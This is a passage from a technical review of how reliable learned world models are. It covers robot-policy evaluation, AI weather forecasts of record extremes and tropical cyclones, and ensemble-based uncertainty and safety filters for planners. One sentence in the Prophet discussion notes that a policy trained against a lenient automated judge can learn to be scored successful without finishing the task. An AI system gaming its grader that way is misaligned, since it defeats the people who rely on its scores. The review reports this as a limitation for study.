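| Average overestimate | 5.4 points | 0.4 points |

DreamTrue's overestimate is close to zero because its 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel out. The model still predicted the wrong outcome in about 1 run in 10. Its estimates were more accurate than Ctrl-World's, but the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not show which part of DreamTrue's training helped.

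Part of that training used altered actions without executing them. The developers moved the end point of a recorded motion, generated a video of the result, and had a second model score the video for visible errors, such as an object rising after the gripper missed it. The second model had learned from people's labels on thousands of generated videos. Further training on these scores reduced the share of videos with implausible interactions from 48% to 6% in a test with 160 altered actions.

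Scoring videos with DreamTrue takes much less work than running every action on a robot, but it only checks whether a video is plausible, not whether it is correct. A video in which the gripper narrowly misses a cup can be plausible even if the real gripper would have caught it. CureWM's executed outcomes can correct that kind of error, unlike DreamTrue's scores.

### Where a policy starts to fail

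Even a model that estimates success rates fairly well may not show when a policy becomes unreliable. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing the scene and rerunning the policy, instead of altering its actions. The policy responded to the images the model predicted, and the model then predicted the result of each new action.

One study compared seven world models with a conventional simulator on 20 tasks for a two-armed robot, using five policies. The model DW05 tracked the policies' success rates best, with an average correlation of 0.60. Repeating the runs in the simulator gave a correlation of 0.94, so random variation explains little of DW05's shortfall.

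The researchers then looked for pairs of conditions in which a small change in an object's position, orientation or size lowered a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. They found 60 pairs and ran each policy ten times per condition in every world model. DW05 correctly predicted which condition was worse in 56% of the position tests, 31% of the orientation tests and 29% of the size tests. Predicting no difference counted as wrong, so a score below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model usually picked the wrong condition. Repeated simulator runs scored at least 95%.

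In one example, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's actual success rate in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all models and pairs, 95% of the predicted changes were too small. Some of these errors may not reflect optimism, because a model that predicts failure under both conditions also misses the drop. Either way, a developer would misjudge where the policy can operate safely.

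Models also predicted failures at the wrong stage of a task. When one policy sorted blocks by size, 66% of its runs in the simulator failed while grasping the smallest block and 16% while placing it. DreamDojo predicted 6% and 46%. An engineer relying on it would work on how the policy places the block, when the policy fails more often at grasping it.

### Learning from imperfect predictions

These errors do not make a model useless for training. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, trained robot policies on video from a world model called Prophet. For the real-robot tasks, an automated judge marked each predicted run as a success or a failure, and the training compared runs within a group:

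$$\tilde R_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

$R_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's average and standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If Prophet had shown every run succeeding and the judge had scored every run a success, every $\tilde R_i$ would have been zero and the policy would have had nothing to learn from. But training raised success on real robots by 24% to 30%, so the predicted outcomes must have varied with the policy's actions in a broadly useful way. The gain is only indirect evidence of how well Prophet predicts failures, because a policy can improve even if the model misses many of them, as long as better actions score higher on average.

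The judge was probably somewhat lenient, because the researchers wanted it to recognise most real successes. In the task of pulling a tissue from a box, for example, it was instructed not to give a success easily but also to accept a partial pull. A policy trained with such a judge can learn to be marked successful without completing the task.

For the LIBERO tasks, they corrected the judge by running the same actions in Prophet and in a conventional simulator, then training the judge to predict the simulator's outcome from Prophet's video. The judge can then learn that a slightly odd-looking success in the video usually means a real failure. This correction can't help when Prophet's video of a failure looks exactly like one of a success, and it requires a simulator that already gives the right outcome.

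## Forecast records: AI weather models at and beyond the extremes

Weather is a stronger test than dashcam footage or robot trials because instruments record the outcome almost everywhere, extremes appear at their natural rate, and anyone can check a forecast a few days later. AI weather models are learned dynamics models that predict the state of the atmosphere in steps of 6 or 12 hours. Most learn from ERA5, a gridded reconstruction of past weather that the European forecasting centre ECMWF makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

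ECMWF also forecasts the same days by solving the equations of atmospheric motion. These forecasts give a rough idea of how predictable each extreme was, whereas it is hard to judge from crash footage how predictable a crash was. If the physics-based model predicted a record and the AI model didn't, the record was probably at least partly predictable.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 studies that compare AI and physics-based weather models. AI models did better on most average scores. For example, GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution forecast, on 90% of 1,380 measures. AI models also mostly did better on temperature extremes and the paths of tropical cyclones, but physics-based models tended to do better on the intensity of extreme events and on record-breaking events.

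### A test on local records

The largest study of records in that review is *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). They divided the world into cells a quarter of a degree wide (about 28 km at the equator). For each cell and calendar month, they took the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the period that nearly all the AI models were trained on. Anything more extreme in a test year counted as a record. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

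Heat records made up about 1 in 1,100 of the cases tested (each case is one cell at one time), too few to affect an average score much.

Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), but Pangu-Weather did not. All three AI models predicted wind better than HRES. But HRES had smaller errors than every AI model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at nearly all lead times, and the gap was widest at short ones. GraphCast had larger errors than HRES on these records even though the version used for its 2020 forecasts had also trained on data from 2018 and 2019.

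The AI forecasts were too cool during heat records and too warm during cold ones. Their error grew almost in proportion to how far the old record was exceeded, as if the forecasts were loosely capped near the most extreme value in the training data. Some growth is expected from any imperfect forecast, because selecting more extreme outcomes also selects larger errors. But the same selection applied to HRES, and its error grew much less for heat and wind and hardly at all for cold.

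The AI models also predicted too few records, which gave them low recall. HRES predicted about the right number, with slightly too many heat records at short lead times.

One heatwave can break records in many neighbouring grid cells, so the study has far fewer independent events than records, and its error margins are probably too narrow. The same pattern appeared in 2018, which is better evidence that the result was not a fluke of one year's weather.

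### Guarding against the forecaster's dilemma

Scoring models only on cases where a record occurred can favour one that exaggerates, so Zhang and colleagues added other checks. Across all cases, HRES's errors showed no sign of general exaggeration. They also compared HRES with a version of GraphCast adapted to ECMWF's operational data, using only cases where both models predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, but this much smaller set excludes every record that either model missed.

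The third check compared recall with precision, the share of predicted records that really occurred. They shifted each forecast by a multiple $g$ of its usual local variation $\sigma$:

$$\text{shifted forecast}=\text{forecast}+g\,\sigma$$

Raising $g$ makes a model predict more heat records, which increases recall but also adds false alarms. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, so making the AI forecasts uniformly hotter would catch more records but produce more false alarms than HRES does at that recall.

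The comparison might also have been skewed because HRES and the AI models were graded against different reconstructions of the weather. But HRES still did better on record-breaking events when the researchers graded it and the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather against the same ECMWF data.

### Errors that several models share

The AI models also tended to forecast records in the same places. Zhang and colleagues marked each forecast as 1 if it exceeded the old record and 0 if not, and found positive correlations between all the AI models. They concluded that the models tend to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data.

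The correlations are weaker evidence for shared errors than that conclusion suggests, because two models that both predict records well will also agree with each other. Measuring shared errors requires looking only at the records that occurred and counting how often both models missed the same one. If two models each miss 60% of records and their misses are independent, both will miss the same record 36% of the time. A figure well above that would suggest a shared cause, which could be either a gap in the training data or weather that is hard to predict. The models' common soft ceiling makes shared errors likely, so a second AI model trained on ERA5 may be a poor check on the first.

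### Single forecasts and ensembles

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each produce a single forecast, and training rewards them for keeping it close to the average of the possible outcomes. This averaging explains why they predicted too few records, but it doesn't fully explain their larger errors when records occurred.

Suppose the record is 40°C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C. A model that forecasts the average, 40°C, never predicts a new record and is 2°C too low whenever one occurs. A model that picks one of the two outcomes at random predicts 42°C half the time. On days that reach 42°C, it is also 2°C too low on average, but its root mean squared error is larger, at 2.8°C compared with 2°C. HRES forecasts something close to one possible future, so if averaging were the only difference between it and the AI models, its error on records should have been larger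 than theirs. Its error was smaller, which suggests that it predicted these events better.

Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of sampled forecasts representing a range of possible futures. Zhang and colleagues expected these models to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. But in October 2026, Wessel and colleagues found that the probabilistic AI models they tested beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region and at every lead time they considered, even after the physics-based forecasts were statistically corrected. The AI models missed fewer records, and weather station measurements confirmed the result. *Beyond the record* (2026), another test of probabilistic AI forecasts, also disputes the claim that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

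Messori and colleagues excluded preprints from their review, and almost all the evaluations they found for record-breaking events used single-forecast AI models. Their conclusion that physics-based models predict records better is well supported for those older AI models. For record heat, the best evidence now favours probabilistic AI models. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold or wind, so physics-based models may still be better for those records.

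### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A record in one grid cell may be ordinary weather elsewhere. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong storms from the training data to test whether a model can predict storms stronger than any it has trained on. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record.

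They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model cheap enough to train repeatedly, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

| Training data | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|
| Full | Nothing |
| No strong cyclones | Every sample with a strong tropical cyclone anywhere |
| Random removal | The same number of samples, none with a strong cyclone |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | Samples with a strong cyclone in the tropical Western Pacific |
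| No strong Atlantic cyclones | Samples with a strong cyclone in the tropical North Atlantic |

Lower air pressure at sea level means a stronger cyclone. The researchers classed cyclones as strong if their pressure was below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 to 5 on the hurricane scale. Removing those samples cut the data by a quarter. They trained five networks on each of the five versions of the data and tested them on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. For each storm, they ran every network from 51 slightly different starting states.

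The winds of one test storm, Hurricane Lee, strengthened by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all 255 forecasts from networks trained on the full data, or on data with random samples removed, predicted that Lee's pressure would fall below 970 hPa, though about a day later than it did. Networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecast was wrong.

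The same thing happened across all 20 storms. When forecasts began while a storm was still weak, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would strengthen until its pressure neared 988 hPa, then almost stop strengthening. When forecasts began after the pressure had fallen below that level, they predicted that the storm would weaken. Removing training data at random did not cause this problem, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. The networks trained without strong cyclones had similar scores to those trained on all the data for global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths, so those scores would not have revealed the problem.

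Learning transferred between oceans. Networks trained without strong Pacific cyclones still predicted that Pacific storms would intensify, many of them to pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Pacific test storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. Results were similar in the Atlantic. Strong storms outside the tropics didn't help, though the training data included many below 988 hPa. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as water vapour condenses, so the same low pressure comes with different winds.

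This experiment is the clearest evidence that missing examples can cause underprediction, because the researchers changed little besides the examples. It covers only one type of storm and one early model, which gives a single forecast. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same weakness, but nobody has repeated the experiment on a probabilistic model.

### Dubai, April 2024

*Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that Dubai Airport received 144 mm of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. In ERA5, which averages rainfall over wider areas, the 12-hour peak for a 100 km square around the city was 60 mm. The highest such figure in the AI models' training data was 33 mm.

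GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, both predicted peaks above 50 mm five days ahead, and GraphCast predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead. These forecasts far exceeded anything in the local record. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) found many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Through what they call translocation, GraphCast could have applied what it learned from those storms to Dubai, as FourCastNet did between oceans.

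To test the idea, they gave GraphCast further training on altered data in which similar storms outside Dubai never produced more than 30 mm of rain. Its forecast for Dubai then fell to slightly above 30 mm. It still predicted the wind and pressure patterns correctly, and its global accuracy barely changed. The result fits translocation, but the altered data were also false evidence that such storms never bring more than 30 mm. Removing the storms and training from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would be a cleaner test, but it would take a great deal of computation for GraphCast.

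ECMWF's physics-based model also predicted the Dubai storm quite accurately. The storm shows that a local record can fall within the range of a global model's training data. Many of the local records that Zhang and colleagues counted may also have had close parallels elsewhere, which would make their test easier than forecasting a true gray swan. The older AI models still did worse than HRES on that test.

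### Tropical cyclones: good locations, weak winds

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. It compared them with IFS-ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. GenCast and FourCastNet 3 forecast 125 storms from 2021 to 2023. FGN and an operational version of GenCast, both trained further on ECMWF's operational data, forecast 53 storms from 2025. Each model produced 49 or 50 sampled forecasts per storm, starting 12 hours before the first reported wind measurement and running for 15 days.

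The researchers turned each set of predicted positions into a probability map and used the log score to grade how much probability it gave the storm's actual position. For 2025, 41 storms had enough matching forecasts to score. FGN did better than the physics-based IFS-ENS on about 90% of them, and GenCast did better on 78%. FGN's average score was 0.93 lower than IFS-ENS's (lower is better), so it typically gave the true position about $e^{0.93}\approx2.5$ times as much probability density. The advantage over IFS-ENS was smaller for the older storms, where GenCast did better on 68% and FourCastNet 3 did better on 58%.

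The location score leaves out sampled forecasts in which the tracking program found no matching storm, which were about 21% of FGN's forecasts and 34% of IFS-ENS's. Some of these misses may be reasonable, since a storm that is just forming may never develop. But the test included only storms that became hurricanes, so it can't measure how often the models predict hurricanes that never form.

FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles also had too little spread. The actual wind fell outside the range of sampled forecasts too often, and more often above it than below. IFS-ENS had too much spread. FGN would usually be the better guide for deciding where to evacuate, but its wind forecasts need correction before someone uses them to judge whether a roof will hold.

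A model can also predict cyclone paths well on average but fail on rare ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths better than physics-based models overall from 2020 to 2024, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

### Why predicted peaks are too low

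A lack of comparable storms in the training data cannot explain every weak forecast. Sun and colleagues examined the five heaviest Dubai-type rainstorms of 2020–2023, each of which brought about 90 to 100 mm in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts of them peaked at only 30 to 60 mm, even though its training data included storms of that type with up to 126 mm.

Smoothing is a likely cause. If a model predicts a sharp band of rain 50 km from where it falls, squared error penalises it twice, once for the rain it misplaced and once for the rain it missed. A broad, weak band has a lower expected penalty. Neural networks also tend to learn large patterns more easily than small ones. FuXi's forecasts for Dubai fit this explanation. It predicted 44 mm one day ahead, above the local training maximum, but only about 25 mm five days ahead. The event was equally rare in both forecasts, so rarity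 alone can't explain the difference.

Sampling from a distribution reduces smoothing, but GenCast and FGN both sample and still predict cyclone winds that are too weak. A plausible cause is the reference data, ERA5, which underestimates the strongest cyclone winds, so a model that copied it perfectly would too. Even after further training on ECMWF's operational data, which have stronger winds, the two models' wind strengths remained closer to ERA5's than to the operational data's. This doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weakness, since Chalumeau and colleagues did not train a version without it.

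The choice of reference data can also change how many record-breaking events a test includes. When Zhang and colleagues used ECMWF's operational data to identify which 2020 winds broke the ERA5 records, the count rose from 53,345 to 338,235, possibly because those data have finer resolution. Many of the extra records may come from the change of dataset rather than from unusual weather.

Different explanations can apply to different forecasts. For cyclones stronger than any in the data, the withheld-storm experiment is strong evidence that missing examples cause the underprediction. For heavy rain several days ahead, smoothing matters at least as much. Errors inherited from ERA5 seem the best explanation so far for the newest models' errors in cyclone winds. The success on record heat suggests that the training objective matters too, but the newer models also differ from the older ones in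 other ways, and no study has changed only the objective and then tested forecasts of records.

### Remedies that have results and remedies that don't

Combining AI with a physics-based model has the most evidence behind it. One approach uses the AI model for large-scale weather and the physics-based model for local detail. In one study that Messori and colleagues describe, forecasters fed Pangu-Weather's forecasts into a regional physics-based model for the July 2023 floods in North China. This gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead, compared with 3 days when the input came from a conventional model. The study covered only one event, but other hybrids also improved forecasts of rain, wind and cyclone strength, usually compared with the physics-based model alone. Few of these tests included record-breaking events.

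FuXi-Extreme adds a generative model to FuXi to restore fine detail to its smooth forecasts. In global tests, it beat HRES on extreme rain, wind and temperature but did worse on cyclone intensity.

Several other ideas have had little or no testing on records. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extreme events from climate simulations to the training data, and rare-event sampling could produce such events with less computation. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona until an AI model simulated it following a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They propose using such storms as training data. However, an AI model that has never trained on the most extreme storms may generate unrealistic ones, and training on those would pass their errors to the new model.

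Another popular proposal is to enforce physical constraints. FourCastNet's cyclones violated a basic balance between wind and pressure near the storm centre, about equally whether or not the training data included strong cyclones. Enforcing this balance might therefore make the storms more realistic without making them strong enough.

Whether a correction is worth its false alarms depends on the cost of protection and the loss it prevents. If protection costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, acting saves money on average when the probability of the event exceeds $C/L$. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison on temperature and wind extremes in which the physics-based HRES caught more events and the AI model AIFS raised fewer false alarms. HRES was more valuable where protection was cheap relative to the loss, and AIFS where it was expensive. In KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More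 Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), Zhang advises against relying on AI alone for high-risk uses until its weaknesses are fixed, and the researchers recommend running both kinds of model.

### What carries over to cars and robots

Developers of driving models could copy the withheld-storm experiment by removing severe crashes from the training data, keeping minor ones, training several networks from scratch and testing them on the severe crashes. None of the driving studies described earlier did this, so it is unknown whether a model can learn about high-speed collisions from low-speed ones.

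The transfer between oceans suggests that crash footage from one city could improve predictions in another. But the failure to learn from storms outside the tropics suggests that the examples need to share a mechanism, not just a measurement such as speed. Rear-end collisions at 50 km/h may be little help in predicting what happens when a pedestrian steps out in front of a car travelling at that speed.

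Weather data also don't have the survivorship bias that driving data have, because ERA5 includes storms regardless of how much damage they do. AI weather models still underpredicted extremes, so adding the missing crashes to a driving dataset may not be enough to correct underprediction.

Running a physics-based model alongside the learned one is harder for driving than for weather, because mechanics can predict whether a car will stop in time, but no comparable equations predict whether another driver will brake. Weather forecasts are also easier to trust in one respect, because they don't feed a planner that searches through thousands of possible actions and can end up choosing one whose danger the model missed.

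## Ensembles and pessimistic planning: using disagreement as a warning

A planner that searches thousands of actions would be safer if it had a way to identify unreliable predictions. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a set of dynamics models trained separately for the same task, and compare their predictions. The models should make similar predictions in situations that resemble many recorded cases, but they extrapolate differently when there are few such cases. The spread of their predictions therefore gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge.

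In the standard method, developers train $M$ neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Network $m$ predicts an average outcome $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, which is its estimate of the randomness in the world. The variance of the combined forecast then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}\sigma_m^2}_{\text{randomness}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

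The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) calls ensembling the de facto gold standard for estimating uncertainty in neural networks, though its advantage narrows once the individual networks are well calibrated.

Suppose five models predict the gap to the car ahead two seconds from now, and each estimates a standard deviation of 1 metre for the randomness in that gap.

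| Situation | Predicted gaps (m) | Average (m) | Disagreement (standard deviation, m) | Actual gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic, many examples | 19.6, 19.8, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 | 20.0 | 0.26 | 20 |
| Braking on ice, few examples | 4, 7, 11, 15, 18 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 6 |
| Car ahead crashes and stops dead, no examples | 19.6, 19.8, 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 | 20.0 | 0.26 | 0 |

On ice, the average is 5 metres too high, but the models' disagreement gives a planner good reason to slow down. In the last case, all five models predict ordinary traffic and disagree as little as they do on a clear road.

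### From averaging to pessimism

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua et al., 2018) introduced PETS, a planner that uses five models. Each model learns from its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement and the same size as the original, so each resample repeats some records and omits about 37% of them. If the data contain one crash, there is an 89% chance that some of the models train on it and others don't, which tends to make them disagree about it. Resampling can't add a crash to data that contain none.

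PETS runs many rollouts of each candidate action sequence, spread across the five models, and averages the predicted rewards. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. On one simulated running task, it needed an eighth as much data as a leading method without a dynamics model. But averaging doesn't penalise disagreement. Suppose four models predict a reward of 10 for a fast plan and the fifth predicts a crash, with a reward of −20, while all five predict 3 for a slow plan. PETS would choose the fast plan, which averages 4. The standard deviation of the fast plan's five rewards is 12. If the planner subtracted half of that from the average, the fast plan would score −2 and the planner would choose the slow one, which would still score 3.

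Penalties of this kind became common in 2020, in work on learning from a fixed set of recordings, where the software can't correct a model's errors by trying things out. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, replaced the reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates the model's error for action $a$ in state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The aim is a lower bound. If $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in the real environment, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ is its total penalised reward in the learned model, then

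$$J(\pi)\ge\tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{if}\quad d\big(\hat T(s,a),T(s,a)\big)\le u(s,a)\ \text{ for all } s,a$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the predicted distribution of next states, $\hat T$, and the true one, $T$. The bound holds only if $u$ is at least as large as the model's real error everywhere and $\lambda$ is large enough to cover the effect of such an error on all future rewards. Under these conditions, a policy does at least as well in reality as it does in the penalised model.

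The condition requires a large penalty even when crashes are rare. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, which makes the theoretical $\lambda$ 99. If the true probability of a crash is 1% and the model predicts zero, the predicted and true probabilities differ by 0.01 for the crash and 0.01 for the safe outcomes, so $d$ is 0.02. The penalty must then be at least 1.98, almost twice the largest one-step reward. An error estimate based on disagreement would give no penalty if every model gave the crash zero probability.

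In practice, Yu and colleagues set $u$ to the largest amount of randomness that any model in the ensemble predicts, and choose $\lambda$ by hand. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. It still helped in one test, where a simulated four-legged robot had to run at an angle after training on recordings of it running straight ahead. With the penalty, the policy scored 2,531, compared with 14 for a similar method without it and 2,312 for the best recording.

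Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) used a stricter rule in *MOReL*. They trained four models and measured the largest difference between any two predictions. If it exceeded a threshold, the rollout ended in a state called HALT with a large negative reward. With a threshold of 5 metres, the icy road in the table would trigger HALT because its predictions differ by up to 14 metres, but the unforeseen crash would not because its predictions differ by only 0.7 metres. MOPO's softer penalty lets a policy take a few uncertain steps and return to states that the data covers well.

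MOReL also has a theorem. If the model's error is at most $\alpha$ in every state and action that it treats as known, and the starting states are right, a policy's value in the pessimistic model exceeds its real value by no more than

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

With the same rewards and discount as before, an $\alpha$ of 1% allows the pessimistic value to exceed the real one by up to 198. Total reward can only range from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing unless the model is far more accurate than that. In experiments on simulated walking and running tasks, however, the pessimistic value never substantially exceeded the real one as training progressed.

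### Blind spots that the models share

Disagreement measures how far the models' predictions vary, which is only part of their error. For squared error, the standard breakdown is

$$\text{expected error}=\text{randomness}+\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

When the car ahead stops dead in the example, the variance is 0.07 and the squared bias is 400. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) argue in *Position* that such methods can't measure the bias, because that requires knowing the truth. They demonstrate this with an ensemble fitted to a curve that oscillates rapidly on one side. Regularisation, which discourages overly complex fits, made the networks miss the oscillations. The networks' disagreement stayed low there, and their estimates of the randomness in the data included part of their own error.

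That misattribution might even help MOPO when the recordings contain surprising events that the models predict poorly, because MOPO's penalty depends on predicted randomness. It can't help with a hazard missing from the recordings, because that hazard produces no unexplained error during training.

Different starting weights don't guarantee different predictions either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined networks that learn from linked data points. The members of each ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and their predictions stayed similar when conditions changed and their errors grew. AI weather models trained on the same reconstruction of past weather may also share errors.

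The problem is worse for large models because an ensemble of them requires so much computation and storage. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that running the members in parallel saves time but does not reduce total computation or storage. Developers of camera-based models therefore often train one large model and add several small predictors that read its internal state. If the large model leaves a pedestrian out of that state, the small predictors cannot disagree about where the pedestrian will walk.

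### Recent tests of disagreement as a warning

The strongest case for using disagreement comes from Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. A safety filter lets a robot follow its normal policy until the filter predicts trouble, then switches to a backup policy. In one example, a model trained without recordings of a car entering a hazardous area predicted that a car driven into it would jump to a safe spot in the next image. Their method, UNISafe, treats any transition with high disagreement as a failure, so the filter steers away from unfamiliar situations as well as known hazards. They report that it prevented failures in simulation and on a real robot arm that a person controlled remotely to pull blocks from a Jenga tower.

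UNISafe sets its threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to find a level that familiar transitions will exceed only at a chosen rate. This limits false alarms on familiar transitions but does not guarantee that the filter will detect any particular share of hazards, because setting a recall target would require labelled examples of unfamiliar transitions.

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement can fade during a rollout while the error grows. They trained five small predictors on the internal states of a widely used type of camera-based model, in four simulated control tasks. Then they ran 50-step rollouts and carried out the same actions in the simulator to measure the error. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, disagreement began high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, even as the predicted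 body positions moved further from the true positions. The predicted rewards were also too high on average.

They suggest that the model's rollouts drift towards situations common in its training data, where the predictors agree. If a driving model did the same, a rollout that began with a skid could turn into ordinary driving, and disagreement would be low by the end. Stopping the rollout as soon as disagreement is high, as MOReL does, should catch some of these cases. It would not catch rollouts from familiar states, in which disagreement stayed low while errors built up. The study shows how the warning can fail, but it tested balancing and running rather than rare hazards, so it doesn't measure how often the warning would miss a crash.

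Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, measured collisions directly. A simulated robot with a laser distance sensor crossed a 10-metre square containing eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner's score combined progress to the goal, a small penalty for large actions and one of several risk signals.

| Risk signal | Collisions, no penalty | Collisions, strong penalty | AUROC for collisions |
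|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between models | 26% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Predictor trained on past collisions | 26% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Time until an obstacle is too close | 26% | 11% | Not reported |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 26% | 1% | 1.00 |

With 200 runs per setting, the rise from 26% to 34% could be chance, but penalising disagreement clearly did not produce the large reductions that the other signals did. Near moving obstacles, disagreement had a slightly negative correlation with closeness to an obstacle, because the models could predict an obstacle's movement well once they had observed it. Low disagreement therefore does not imply safety, since a robot can confidently predict that it is about to hit a wall.

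Wang's test is weaker evidence against MOPO and MOReL than it first appears. Its scoring rule had no penalty for predicted collisions, so disagreement had to replace that penalty instead of supplementing it. Wang also limits the finding to settings with hidden information and sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe, and notes that uncertainty penalties work better elsewhere. Wang's proposed check is useful in any setting. It compares a risk signal with recorded outcomes before the signal is used in a planner, and rejects it if its AUROC is below 0.65.

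### Correcting the safety estimate from live errors

A robot in operation has one source of information that its models can't share in getting wrong, which is what happens next. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use it to adjust a safety filter. At each step, the model predicts its next internal state $\hat z_t$. When the camera image arrives, the software infers the state $z_t$ from it and measures the prediction error:

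$$e_t=\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert$$

Recent errors set a radius $q$ around the next prediction. The filter then looks for the most dangerous state within that radius:

$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1})=\min_{\lVert z-\hat z_{t+1}\rVert\le q}V(z)$$

The learned safety value $V(z)$ is negative if the robot will fail from state $z$ whatever it does. The backup policy takes over if $\bar V$ falls to a chosen threshold.

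The software adjusts the radius to keep the share of errors outside it near a fixed target, 20% in these tests. Each error outside the radius raises the percentile used to set the next radius by 4 points, for example from the 80th to the 84th, and each error inside lowers it by 1 point. A cap, calibrated on held-out recordings, limits the radius. The filter starts at the cap, so it is most cautious when it has the least live data.

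In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that raised its speed by half. The model's 1,500 training drives had no such zone. UNISafe's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car clear.

They then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and succeeded about as often as the others. When they delayed the camera images or changed the time between predictions, their filter had the highest success rate, but UNISafe had the fewest failures. UNISafe often treated ordinary contact between objects as unfamiliar, repeatedly switched to the backup policy, and left the task unfinished.

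The last test used a real robot arm to replay throws of a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each method was tested in three conditions, each with 20 throws that had originally missed and 20 that had succeeded. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, both Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe prevented many misses, while two other filters prevented few. When images were delayed by ten frames, or two-thirds of a second, the best competing method prevented half as many misses as Cao and Bansal's filter. The delayed images looked familiar, so there was little to make the ensemble's predictions differ.

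### Whether the correction comes before the danger

The correction works only if a visible error comes before the harm. The slippery zone produced one because the car entered it some way before the obstacle. Suppose instead a car is travelling at 50 km/h and its filter runs 15 times a second, the rate used on the real arm. The car moves 0.9 metres between checks and needs about 12 metres to stop with hard braking on a dry road. The filter has time to act if the first error appears 30 metres before an obstacle, but not if the first error is a pedestrian stepping out 5 metres ahead.

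Live prediction errors also test the model only on the action the robot is taking. A model may predict steady driving perfectly and still be wrong about the swerve its planner is evaluating.

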